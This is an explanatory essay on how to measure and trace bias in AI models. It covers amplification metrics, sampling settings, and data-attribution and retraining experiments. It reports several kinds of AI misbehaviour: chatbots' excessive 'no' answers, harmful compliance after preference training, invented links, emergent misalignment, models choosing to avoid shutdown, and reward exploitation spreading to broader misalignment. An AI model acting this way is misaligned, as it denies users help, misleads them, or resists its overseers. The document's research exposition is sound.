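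People often judge harm from acting more severely than equal harm from doing nothing, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. Chatbots showed this bias more strongly than people did on a set of questions about helping others, described in 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time on average when it meant carrying on as before, such as staying in a disliked job that helps many people.

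The models also tended to answer "no" regardless of the question. The researchers measured this by wording each dilemma in two ways, so that a consistent adviser who said yes to one version would say no to the other. In dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, the wording shifted people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points and the four models' answers by between 9.8 and 33.7 points.

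This design makes it easier to say what the intended behaviour is. People disagree about whether to leave a meeting to help a roommate, but hardly anyone wants advice that changes because the question asks about staying instead of leaving. Cheung and colleagues could therefore identify a fault without deciding which moral view was correct. Comparing the models with human participants also showed that the models weren't simply reproducing a human fault at the human rate.

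A bias that is stronger in a model than in people might still begin as imitation and grow during training. The fourth experiment tested this by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chatbot made from it, and Centaur, which was trained further on data from psychology experiments. Dolan reports that the chatbot showed strong omission and yes–no biases, while the base model and Centaur did not. If the biases came from simple imitation, we would expect the reverse, because the base model and Centaur were trained most directly to reproduce what people write or choose. Maier attributes the biases to post-training towards what the company and its users considered good behaviour for a chatbot. The comparison supports this explanation for Llama 3.1, but the experiment included no base models for the other three chatbots, and their biases could have a different origin.

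## Measuring whether a model copies or exaggerates its training data

Comparing a model with recruiters can miss copying if the model learned from other people, so a more direct test compares the model with its training data. If both show the same gap, the data are enough to explain it. A larger gap in the model is called bias amplification, and something other than the data must have added the excess.

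### Two formulas

The standard measure comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*. They trained a program to label photographs with an activity and the person doing it. Women made up 66% of the people cooking in the training data, but 84% in the program's labels for new photographs.

For an activity o and a gender g, let b(o, g) be g's share of the people doing o in the training data, and b̂(o, g) the same share in the program's labels. Zhao and colleagues take every pair for which b(o, g) is above one half and calculate

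mean amplification = (1 / number of activities) × Σ [b̂(o, g) − b(o, g)]

Cooking adds 0.84 − 0.66 = 0.18 to the sum. The average over 212 activities was 0.050, or 5 percentage points, although fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification. The average was 0.072 for activities in which one gender had a share above 70%.

Wang and Russakovsky (2021) argue in *Directional Bias Amplification* that this formula can get the direction of a bias wrong when the data contain more men than women. Suppose a set of photographs shows 90 men, 30 of them cooking, and 30 women, 20 of them cooking. Men are 60% of the cooks, so the formula treats cooking as a male activity, although the women are twice as likely to be cooking. A program that labels every woman as cooking, and no man, scores 0 − 0.6 = −0.6, which looks like a large reduction in bias even though the program exaggerates the pattern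 in the data.

Wang and Russakovsky's own formula starts from the change in how often the program gives people in group g the label o:

Δ(o, g) = P(program assigns o | g) − P(o | g)

Δ keeps its sign if o and g occur together more often than expected by chance in the training data, meaning that P(o and g) > P(o) × P(g). Otherwise, its sign is reversed. The measure is the average of the resulting values over all pairs. In the example, the rate for women rises from 67% to 100% and the rate for men falls from 33% to 0%, so the measure is +0.33. A second version swaps o and g to show how the activity affects the program's guess about gender.

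Separating the two directions helps to locate a fault. In another of Zhao and colleagues' tests, men's share of the people pictured with keyboards rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the program's labels. Wang and Russakovsky found that the program had detected too few keyboards in pictures of men. The increase came from labeling too many people as men when a keyboard was in the picture.

The directional formula needs the right answer for every test case, and it uses the training data as the standard. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024), a survey, points out that a model with different rates for men and women shows no amplification if the training data have those same rates. The measured amplification for COMPAS, the program for predicting reoffending, is close to zero at almost every cut-off, despite its unequal false positive rates.

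When a task has no right answer, the researcher has to choose a baseline. Wang and Russakovsky had a language model fill in pronouns in sentences about occupations. The model showed no amplification compared with American employment statistics, but its amplification was 0.137 compared with equal use of "he" and "she" and 0.037 compared with English Wikipedia. Only the Wikipedia comparison bears on whether the model exaggerated its training data, because Wikipedia was part of that data.

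Amplification also varies between training runs. Models that differ only in their random starting point can be equally accurate but differ considerably in bias, so one run is weak evidence.

### Exaggeration without bad data

A model can exaggerate a pattern in its training data even if the data are accurate and it has learned them perfectly. Suppose 70% of the nurses in a collection of text are women, and a language model has learned this proportion exactly. If the model chooses each nurse's gender at random with those probabilities, about 70% of the nurses it writes about will be women, but if it always chooses the more likely gender, all of them will be women.

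Language models usually have a setting called *temperature*, t, that covers the range between these two rules. If p is the learned probability of one of two options, the model chooses that option with probability

p^(1/t) / [p^(1/t) + (1 − p)^(1/t)]

At t = 1 the split stays at 70/30. Setting t = 0.5 squares the probabilities, which gives 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84/16. As t approaches 0, the split approaches 100/0. A temperature above 1 weakens the pattern, and at t = 2 the split is about 60/40.

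Developers have ordinary reasons to build models that favour the more likely option. If 70% of nurses are women, guessing "woman" for every nurse is right 70% of the time, while guessing "woman" for a random 70% of nurses and "man" for the rest is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Zhao and colleagues note that a simple classifier trained only for accuracy on unbalanced data learns to predict the majority label every time.

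Ranking can have the same effect in hiring. Suppose recruiters shortlisted 42 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, and a program knows only the applicants' gender. It gives each man a 42% chance and each woman a 30% chance, matching the data. If the company then shortlists the 72 applicants with the highest scores, all 72 are men, and the gap in shortlisting rates grows from 12 percentage points to 72. More information about the applicants would usually make the gap smaller, but the company, not the recruiters, would be responsible for any excess due to the ranking.

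The cut-off for calling someone a man seems to explain much of the amplification in Zhao and colleagues' test on everyday objects such as keyboards. The program labelled 75.6% of people as men, when 71.2% were. Wang and Russakovsky changed only the cut-off, so that the overall share came out about right, and amplification measured by the original formula fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Because that formula has flaws, the near-zero average doesn't prove that every stereotype had gone.

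The same effect complicates audits such as the one by Gao and colleagues, who had each model give its most likely answer. If a model's probability of "yes" is 52% for one name and 48% for another, it accepts the first and rejects the second, which exaggerates the 4-point difference. If the probabilities are 90% and 86%, it accepts both, and the audit misses the difference.

### Image generators: settings and depth

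Diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in a series of steps. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing the settings for this process, without retraining the model, affects bias. They trained small models on data with a known bias, such as handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. In one version, 90% of the images of each digit had the background colour assigned to that digit. They then varied the settings and counted how many generated images had the assigned colour.

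One important setting is *guidance*, which pushes an image towards the requested category. At each step the model makes a prediction for the category, s(y), and one for images in general, s(∅). The program then uses

s(y) + w × [s(y) − s(∅)]

A larger guidance weight w exaggerates whatever distinguishes the category from the average. In tests with two digits, the output was less biased than the training data when guidance was low and steps were few, and more biased when guidance was high.

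With ten digits, strong guidance exaggerated the colours of 0 to 5 but under-produced those of 6 to 9. Grey, the colour assigned to 9, disappeared. Roos and colleagues suggest that guidance pushed the images away from grey because it is the average of all the colours.

Increasing the number of steps also increased the bias. When Roos and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a portrait photo of a lawyer, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7% as they added steps, so women fell from about 1 in 20 lawyers to 1 in 77. The bias kept growing well after image quality stopped improving. The researchers had no figure for lawyers in the training data, so the result shows that the number of steps changes the bias, but not that the bias exceeds that of the data.

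In the small models, the number of steps had an effect only when the program added fresh noise as it ran. In Stable Diffusion, it had an effect even without added noise, so the explanation is still uncertain. Roos and colleagues argue that using a very large number of steps comes closest to showing what a model has learned. That may be the best choice for research, but an investigator needs the settings used at the time of the incident.

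The design of the network can matter as well. Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*, kept the data the same and varied the number of encoding blocks, the stages that turn an image into a more abstract description. They trained models on photographs of celebrities, 58.32% of them women, and counted the women in the images the models generated:

| Encoding blocks | Women in generated images |
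|---|---|
| 2 | 59.67% |
| 2 (enlarged) | 59.15% |
| 3 | 60.82% |
| 4 | 62.78% |
| 5 | 69.64% |
| 6 | 71.15% |

The enlarged model, a control with about as many adjustable parameters as the deepest one, stayed close to the data. This suggests that depth, rather than size, caused the amplification. Hakemi and colleagues found a similar pattern in models trained on the digits 6 and 9, in proportions from 60/40 to 90/10. They argue that a more abstract description merges neighbouring examples, which then look like the majority.

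The overall increase of almost 13 points is large, and more than half of it comes between four and five blocks. But the table gives a single figure for each model, and bias can vary between training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### Comparing a model with the wrong data

Some apparent amplification comes from the way researchers make the comparison. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, had Stable Diffusion generate images for 62 occupations. They compared these with the training images whose captions mentioned the same occupation. If G is the percentage of women in the generated images and D the percentage in the training images, their measure for each occupation is

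amplification = |G − 50| − |D − 50|

The average was 12.57 points. For engineers, 25% of the training images showed women, but only 10% of the generated ones did.

However, people write captions differently from prompts. In captions, they mention gender more often when it is unusual for the job. For example, 68% of the training images of female mechanics had captions that stated gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. The researchers' prompts never stated a gender. Among training images of engineers with captions that also didn't state gender, only 10% showed women, the same share as in the generated images.

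Seshadri and colleagues then made the comparison progressively fairer:

| Comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions that don't state a gender | 8.66 |
| Only captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as prompts | 0.68 |
| The same, for captions that don't state a gender | 2.05 |

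The 0.68 makes the model look better than it should, because more than half of the captions state a gender and the model almost always follows the stated gender. The 2.05 in the last row is more informative. With both restrictions in place, amplification ranged from 1.11 points for one prompt to 8.72 for another, so differences in wording may not explain all of the amplification, and the sampling settings may also have contributed.

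These results strengthen the case for imitation. Stable Diffusion seems to have learned the human writing habit of leaving out an engineer's gender when the engineer is a man. But people who ask for an engineer still get a woman only 10% of the time, so the finding changes the explanation without reducing the harm. It also doesn't explain Hakemi and colleagues' results, since their models took no prompts.

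### Larger models and human misconceptions

Outsiders seldom have access to the training data of a commercial language model. They can still compare models of different sizes to check the prediction, mentioned earlier, that larger base models repeat more misconceptions. *TruthfulQA* tested this with 817 questions. The results for the base model GPT-3 were:

| Parameters | True answers | Informative answers | Both true and informative |
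|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

The researchers also changed one to three words in the questions to turn them into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on these matched controls, so the form of the questions probably wasn't what misled them. The researchers had dropped some draft questions because the largest GPT-3 consistently answered them correctly, which might have skewed the results. But the share of true answers also fell with model size, from 43.6% to 26.8%, in the GPT-Neo/J family, which they didn't use for this filtering.

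The first column of the table makes the evidence for imitation look stronger than it is, because it counts irrelevant answers and "no comment" as true, and the smallest model gave many of these. Among informative answers, the share that were true barely changed, from 19.5% in the smallest model to 18.6% in the largest. Larger models mostly replaced unhelpful answers with false ones, rather than replacing true answers with myths. The multiple-choice version is better evidence because it doesn't allow non-answers, and larger models also did worse on it.

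Neither version shows that models repeat myths at the human rate. The human baseline of 94% true answers came from one person with internet access, and the researchers did not measure how often each myth appears in the training text. The main results also used each model's most likely answer, so a myth found in 60% of the relevant passages could appear every time. The model would then be exaggerating its training data as well as copying it.

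An appendix to *TruthfulQA* reports that three later models reversed the trend. Their largest versions improved with size on the multiple-choice questions, though slowly. One was InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further on human preferences. Anthropic trained another to behave as if every conversation began with a prompt encouraging helpful, honest and harmless answers. Without that extra training, Anthropic's model got worse with size, as GPT-3 had. This is good evidence that the extra training, rather than size, caused the improvement.

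The third model, Gopher, was trained on text filtered more heavily for high-quality, scientific sources. A model that imitates better text should repeat fewer myths, so this result is also compatible with imitation. The prompt may have helped too. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on Gopher, describes a prompt that introduced the answers as those of a highly knowledgeable AI. A prompt that encouraged truthfulness raised the largest GPT-3 model's share of true answers from 20.4% to 58.1%, mostly by making its answers less informative.

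Trends can also reverse as models grow. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested models of up to 540 billion parameters on eleven other tasks on which larger models had done worse. Performance fell and then rose again on six tasks, kept falling on four, and improved throughout on one. A decline over a few sizes is therefore only moderate evidence of imitation. Today's assistants go through extensive post-training, so improvement with size is little evidence of what they learned from human text. The test now needs base models of several sizes trained on the same data.

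### What each pattern suggests

If a model's bias is equal to the bias in its training data, the model has probably learned the data faithfully. It has imitated people only if the data record people's choices. A model that matches records of medical costs or arrests may instead have been trained to predict the wrong thing.

If a model's bias is stronger than the bias in its training data, the data probably supplied the direction of the bias, and something else supplied the excess. An investigator can rerun a language model at temperature 1, or an image generator with less guidance, and repeat the comparison using similarly worded prompts and captions. If the excess disappears, the model's learned probabilities probably matched the data, and the cause lies in how someone used or measured the model. If the excess remains, the cause may be the network's design or, for a chatbot, training on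 rewards.

A pattern that is **weaker or reversed** in the model's output is evidence against simple copying, but a high temperature or low guidance can weaken a pattern that the model learned accurately. Temperature can't change which of two options is more likely, because if p is larger than 1 − p, then p^(1/t) is larger than (1 − p)^(1/t) at any temperature t. If a model learned from text in which most nurses are women but writes mostly about male nurses, the investigator should look for another cause, such as the prompt, later training or a comparison with the wrong data. Guidance is harder to rule out as the cause of a reversal in an image generator, since it removed the grey backgrounds from the 9s even though most of the 9s in the training data had them.

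## Tracing a behaviour to a stage of training

A match between a model's bias and the bias in its training data is only a correlation. In a language model, the same tendency may appear in the web text, the example answers and the ratings. To find out which of these causes the behaviour, researchers have to change one and see whether the behaviour changes. Some ways of doing this take much more work than others, and the easiest are the least conclusive.

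### Before and after post-training

The simplest test is to ask a base model and the assistant made from it the same questions. If only the assistant shows a behaviour, post-training seems to be the cause. The comparison of three versions of Llama 3.1 on moral dilemmas used this reasoning.

The largest comparison of this kind suggests that post-training usually moves models away from human behaviour. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how much probability each model gave to what a participant did next. Base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison. The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason.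 In the Qwen family, the difference for instruction-following models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

Binz and colleagues found that a model's favourite answer matches people's choices less often after post-training. Greater certainty alone can't explain this. It would lower the model's score, because people are inconsistent, but it wouldn't change which answer the model favours. The result makes faithful imitation a somewhat less likely explanation for an assistant's behaviour than for a base model's. It is weak evidence about any particular bias, though, because it averages over hundreds of experiments. A model might also predict a prejudiced recruiter's choices well and still treat applicants equally in its own decisions.

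Comparing a model before and after post-training can mislead because post-training may either create a tendency or reveal one. Base models often fail to answer a question, or choose between options almost at random, so a tendency they learned from text may not show until post-training teaches them to answer. For example, the base model T5 scored −0.03 on a test of belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, while the published assistant version scored 0.50. Those scores are consistent with post-training having created the bias or having revealed one that T5 already had.

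The comparison is more useful when both versions can already hold a conversation. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* examines OLMo 2, a model whose developers published checkpoints (saved copies) from between the stages of post-training. One checkpoint came after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns from example answers. The next came after direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. The first checkpoint generally refused prompts that combined a harmful request with a formatting instruction, such as a request for a message of no more than 50 words spreading false information about a competitor. The second often complied. Compliance did not rise in this way without the formatting instruction. This shows that the change happened during the DPO stage, but not yet which data caused it.

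Developers can also leave out a stage. In *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, a Google DeepMind team applied SFT to a version of Gemini that had only been pretrained. Most safety-relevant properties seemed to come from the combination of pretraining and SFT, rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team had not expected this and warns against assuming that it holds for other models. The result also does not show how much pretraining and SFT each contributed.

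### Swapping the post-training data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tried to separate the effects of pretraining and finetuning by exchanging the finetuning data between two models. They trained the base models OLMo-7B and T5-11B each on both Tulu-2 and Flan, the collections of example instructions and answers associated with their respective assistant versions. They call this method cross-tuning. If the examples create the biases, models trained on the same collection should have similar biases, whereas if the base model supplies them, the similarity should be between models made from the same base.

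The researchers trained each of the four combinations three times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. They then tested the twelve models for 32 cognitive biases by comparing answers to a neutral question with answers to a version designed to draw out the bias. To test anchoring, for instance, they asked what share of resources to allocate to a project, and in the second version they first asked whether the share should be more than 74%. Scores run from −1 to 1, where zero means no bias and a positive score means the model's answers shifted in the direction people's usually do.

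Chance alone could reverse a result. The three versions of OLMo trained on Tulu-2 with different random seeds scored −0.53, −0.44 and +0.27 for status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. Averaging across the three seeds helped only moderately. The averages correlated with the published assistants' scores at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

To compare whole patterns of bias, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a vector, a point in a space with 32 dimensions, and measured the distances between models. One of their measures was the silhouette score. For each model, let a be its average distance from the other models in its group and b its average distance from the models in the other group. Then

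s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The average of s over all models is close to 1 if the groups are tight and far apart, and close to 0 if the grouping means nothing. The researchers calculated it from the 32 scores and again from the models' results in thousands of individual scenarios:

| How the models are grouped | Silhouette, 32 biases | Silhouette, scenarios | Distance within groups (32 biases) | Distance between groups (32 biases) |
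|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 | 1.253 | 1.267 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| By an algorithm that sees only the scores | 0.104 | 0.052 | 1.203 | 1.334 |

Grouping by base model worked better than grouping by instruction data on every measure. The algorithm used the scenario results to sort the models into two groups, which matched the two base models with two exceptions. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in six versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained on Tulu-2 or another collection, ShareGPT.

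This is good evidence that the choice of base model mattered more than the choice between these collections, but the grouping by base is weak. On average, models from different bases were only 12% further apart than models from the same base, and models trained on different instruction data were only 4% further apart than models trained on the same data. Much of the variation therefore came from other sources, including chance.

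The researchers' own post-training may also have been too light to test the instruction data fairly. To save money, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, and they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Their T5 models trained on Flan averaged 0.10 on the belief-bias test, far below the published version's 0.50. The Llama 2 and Mistral results partly address this concern, because those models' developers had trained every parameter.

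Other work suggests that some traits survive post-training better than others. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) examined how well models' confidence matched their accuracy, using nine different mixtures of pretraining data. In its smaller models, the correlation between the results before and after SFT was 0.73 for common-sense questions but −0.41 for judging whether one sentence follows from another. With only nine mixtures, a correlation must be stronger than about ±0.67 to be statistically significant, so the evidence that the common-sense results persisted is stronger than the evidence that the others reversed.

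### Why "from pretraining" doesn't mean "copied from people"

The belief-bias scores show what Itzhak and colleagues' result does and doesn't establish. These are averages over three seeds, with the base models' own scores in the first column:

| Base model | Before post-training | Trained on Tulu-2 | Trained on Flan |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.04 | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| T5 | −0.03 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

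Swapping the instruction data barely changed the score, while swapping the base model reversed its sign. But both base models scored near zero before instruction tuning. The same examples then lowered one model's score and raised the other's, so the outcome depended on both pretraining and instruction tuning.

OLMo's negative scores are also hard to explain as imitation. Both base models were trained mostly on human writing, and a positive score means a bias in the same direction as the human one. If pretraining had simply passed on a common human bias, both families of models should have positive scores.

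OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as in training text, so "pretraining" here covers every difference between the two base models. Itzhak and colleagues mention how documents are chosen and filtered, and how text is split into tokens, as possible sources of bias. They had no human participants, so a positive score doesn't show that a model's bias is as large as a human's. A test of imitation would also require varying the human behaviour recorded in the training text, which they didn't do.

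### Estimating the influence of single examples

*Data attribution* estimates how much particular training examples contributed to an output. The direct method is to remove one example, retrain the model and compare the outputs, but this takes a training run for each example. Influence functions use a single trained model to estimate the effect of removing an example.

Let L(z, θ) be the loss, which measures how badly a model with parameters θ predicts a text z. Let θ* be the parameters after training. The influence of a training example z on an output z′ is then

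I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, a list of how quickly the loss changes as each parameter changes. The gradient on the right describes how z pulls on the parameters. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the average training loss curves, and so how strongly the data as a whole resist that pull. Multiplying by H⁻¹ converts the pull into an estimated shift of the parameters, and the gradient on the left converts that shift into a change in how well the model predicts z′. Removing z from a training set of n examples should raise the loss on z′ by about I(z, z′)/n, so a large positive value means z helped the model produce z′.

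Suppose a program learns a single number, θ, to predict the score that recruiters will give an applicant. The training data are 50 scores of 10 and 50 scores of 0, and the loss for a score x is ½(θ − x)². Training settles on the average, 5. The gradient for a score of 10 is 5 − 10 = −5, and H is 1. So by the formula, removing one score of 10 would change θ by about −5/100, from 5 to 4.95. Retraining without that score would give 4.949, the average of the remaining 99.

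If all fifty 10s are removed, the average of the remaining scores is 0, but adding up the separate estimates gives 5 − 50 × 0.05 = 2.5. The formula describes very small changes to the training data, so it can work well for one example and badly for a large group. This is a problem for tracing copied bias, because a common prejudice is likely to appear in thousands of documents.

The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with neural networks. H also has one entry for every pair of parameters, or about 49 quintillion for a model with 7 billion parameters, so researchers have to approximate it. The crudest method ignores H and just measures how similar the two gradients are.

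In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested how well three approximations of influence find the training text behind a model's behaviour. They trained small language models with and without the sentences containing a grammatical pattern or fact. For the cases that the model got right only when it had seen those sentences, they checked whether the influence scores ranked them highly. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked examples contained the pattern. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", the best result was 30%, although a simple word search found the right sentences every time. The best result for facts was 35%.

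Some of the apparent misses may have been real influences. A sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to say "the boy hurt himself". But an investigator who assumed the highest-ranked examples were direct sources of a behaviour would often be wrong.

Tracing is even harder when many documents contain the same information. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on invented facts, so they knew which documents contained each one. When each fact appeared in one document, the TRAK method found the right document about 90% of the time. When each fact appeared in 50 differently worded documents, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%.

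Part of the problem is the usual loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct word. Its gradient contains a factor of 1 − p, so a word the model predicts with 99% confidence counts for only a hundredth as much as it would without that factor. Yu and colleagues removed the factor and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document, which raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. However, they tested this on invented facts with clear sources, and a prejudice spread across ordinary writing usually has no clear source.

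Researchers can calculate the influence of training data exactly, but this takes a lot of computation. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) did it in *MAGIC* by working backwards through every step of training. When they removed random sets of 1% of the data used to fine-tune Gemma-2B, their predictions of the resulting losses had a correlation of 0.97 with the true ones, while existing methods did no better than guessing. Each output under study needs its own backward pass, which takes about as much computation as the training itself. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the computation by studying combinations of outputs in each pass, but the language model in their tests had only 92 million parameters.

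Ilyas and Engstrom's method fixes every random element of training, so its predictions apply to one specific model, which suits an incident investigation. A developer who wants to know whether the next model will behave the same way needs an average over several training runs, since Itzhak and colleagues' results show how much the random seed can matter.

Most investigators of large models still have to approximate the influence of training data. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), several studies have found that these estimates may correspond only weakly to what happens when researchers filter or reweight a language model's data. The estimates are therefore more useful for choosing which data to test than for confirming a diagnosis.

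### Changing the data and retraining

Retraining on altered data is the strongest test because it produces the model that the other methods are meant to predict. It works well on planted errors. *DATE-LM* (2025) describes training data in which researchers had replaced facts with false ones, such as changing Italy to Canada. After they removed the ten most influential examples for each subject and retrained, the models repeated the falsehoods less often.

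Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, studied a less obvious link. Training a model on bad advice in one field can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. After training on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, OLMo 3 gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. The researchers removed a fifth of the examples in different ways, retraining twelve times for each:

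| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random 20% | about 45% |
| The most influential 20% | about 40% |
| The least influential 20% | almost 55% |

The influence scores carried some information, but removing the supposed main causes eliminated only about a ninth of the misaligned answers. The most influential examples also varied between models.

Goodfire's researchers achieved a larger reduction in OLMo 2's harmful compliance. They looked at how the model's internal activity differed between complying and refusing, then searched the 378,000 answer pairs used in DPO for those that differed in the same way. In the highest-ranked pairs, the answer marked as better complied with a crude or explicit request and the other refused. Removing the top 30,000 pairs and repeating DPO reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%. Swapping the "better" and "worse" labels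 on those pairs instead reduced it by 78%. Twenty AI models had generated the answers, and removing the data from the worst four reduced the harmful behaviour by 84%.

These experiments are strong evidence that the preference data caused much of the behaviour. AI models wrote the answers, so the model probably didn't learn the behaviour by copying people directly. The swapped labels suggest a specification failure, because the training rewarded compliance where the developers presumably wanted refusal. But the highest-ranked pairs mostly involved crude comedy, while the harmful prompts also covered topics such as disinformation. If the developers were happy for the model to write crude jokes, those labels were correct, and the model misgeneralised by complying with more serious requests. The diagnosis therefore depends on what the developers intended, which retraining can't show.

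Goodfire has also described a model that gave many more links after DPO, especially on sensitive topics. Almost all of the links were invented. The preference data had apparently rewarded answers that looked well sourced, which makes this a clearer case of specification failure.

### Adding and removing text about AI

Few researchers can afford to repeat pretraining, but Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did so in *Alignment Pretraining*. To test whether models behave badly partly because their training text describes AI systems behaving badly, they compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained the first on ordinary web text. For the second, they filtered out most discussion of AI, replacing about 9% of the documents. For the other two, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the text, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and acted badly (for one model)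 or well (for the other).

The test asked each model, in the role of an AI assistant, to choose between two actions, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown. The researchers had written documents to match some of the questions, and kept other questions back to see whether any effect would spread. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action:

| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
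|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The stories about well-behaved AI had a large effect, including on questions the documents didn't cover. The evidence that stories about bad AI cause harm is weaker. Choosing at random would give 50%, so a score of 51% doesn't show a general preference for misbehaviour, and the added stories had no effect on the other questions. The improvement from filtering is better evidence that ordinary discussion of AI contributes to the problem.

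The researchers then gave all four models the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the one pretrained on text about aligned AI did so 9% of the time. The model pretrained on additional stories about misaligned AI now behaved better than the one pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may suppress bad behaviour more easily when the model represents it more clearly. If so, the effect of a pretraining text can reverse after a later stage of training.

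Each run took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost around $50,000 at the $2.50 an hour Goodfire used for its own estimates. The cost limited Tice and colleagues to one run per condition, so the difference between 45% and 51% could be due to chance, although chance is a poor explanation for a fall to 9%. The models were also far smaller than the leading ones, and they were tested on choosing between two written options, which is much simpler than acting in the world.

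A model influenced by such text may not be copying people. People wrote most of the stories about rogue AI on the web, but the stories describe how machines behave, so a model that learns from them reproduces people's expectations about AI rather than their conduct. The misaligned choices that remained after filtering might come from human conduct, since people also try to protect themselves and gain resources. Testing that would require filtering out descriptions of people doing so, which the experiment did not include.

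### Several sufficient causes

Even a perfect retraining experiment can miss a cause if another cause is enough on its own. Suppose a company's hiring assistant favours men by 12 percentage points. Prejudice in the web text would produce the whole gap by itself, and so would the recruiters' comments used in post-training, but the two together still produce a gap of 12. If the company retrains the assistant after removing only the comments, or only the prejudiced web text, the gap stays at 12. Each experiment seems to show that the removed data didn't cause the gap, but removing both would close it.

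Real training data often contain this kind of redundancy. Paulo and colleagues found that a random 5% of the bad advice was enough to produce roughly the full rate of misaligned answers, which helps explain why removing a random 20% changed nothing. In Sindlinger and colleagues' experiment with Wikipedia, the model trained on the full text learned about 660 of the facts under study. The researchers then removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as a capital and its country, and the retrained model still answered about 60% of those facts correctly. It may have guessed some from other patterns in the text.

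Investigators should therefore test whether a behaviour disappears when they remove a source and whether it appears when they train on that source alone. In the hiring example, training on one prejudiced source at a time would show that each is enough to produce the behaviour.

Causes can also strengthen each other. Suppose the gap is 0 when neither source is prejudiced, 2 points with prejudiced web text alone, 3 with prejudiced comments alone, and 12 with both. If we add the web text first, it accounts for 2 points and the comments for the other 10. If we add the comments first, they account for 3 and the web text for 9. One common solution, the Shapley value, averages the two orders and assigns 5.5 points to the web text and 6.5 to the comments. This method is consistent, but other rules would divide the gap differently, and no further experiment could show which division is correct.

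*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a real example of such an interaction from an Anthropic study. Models that learned to exploit flaws in their rewards also became misaligned more broadly. When the researchers used documents like those in pretraining to break the association between exploiting rewards and being bad, the broader misalignment disappeared. Both the rewards and the earlier association were necessary, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the misalignment came from each.

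### Who can run the tests

Many of these studies use OLMo because its developer, the nonprofit Ai2, publishes the training data and checkpoints as well as the finished models. Few other language models come with all of these. An outsider investigating a commercial chatbot can usually test only the finished version, so they can't compare it with earlier stages of training.

An open model is a limited substitute, since Paulo and colleagues found that influence scores worked best on the model that produced them. The scores also mean little unless the model trained on the documents being scored, which outsiders often can't confirm. For most commercial systems, the developer therefore has to run these experiments or give investigators access to the data and checkpoints. The Goodfire researchers had that access with OLMo, and one of them said in an Ai2 article that they "didn't have to guess" which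 part of the training had produced an effect.

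## Sycophancy and rewards learned from human judgments

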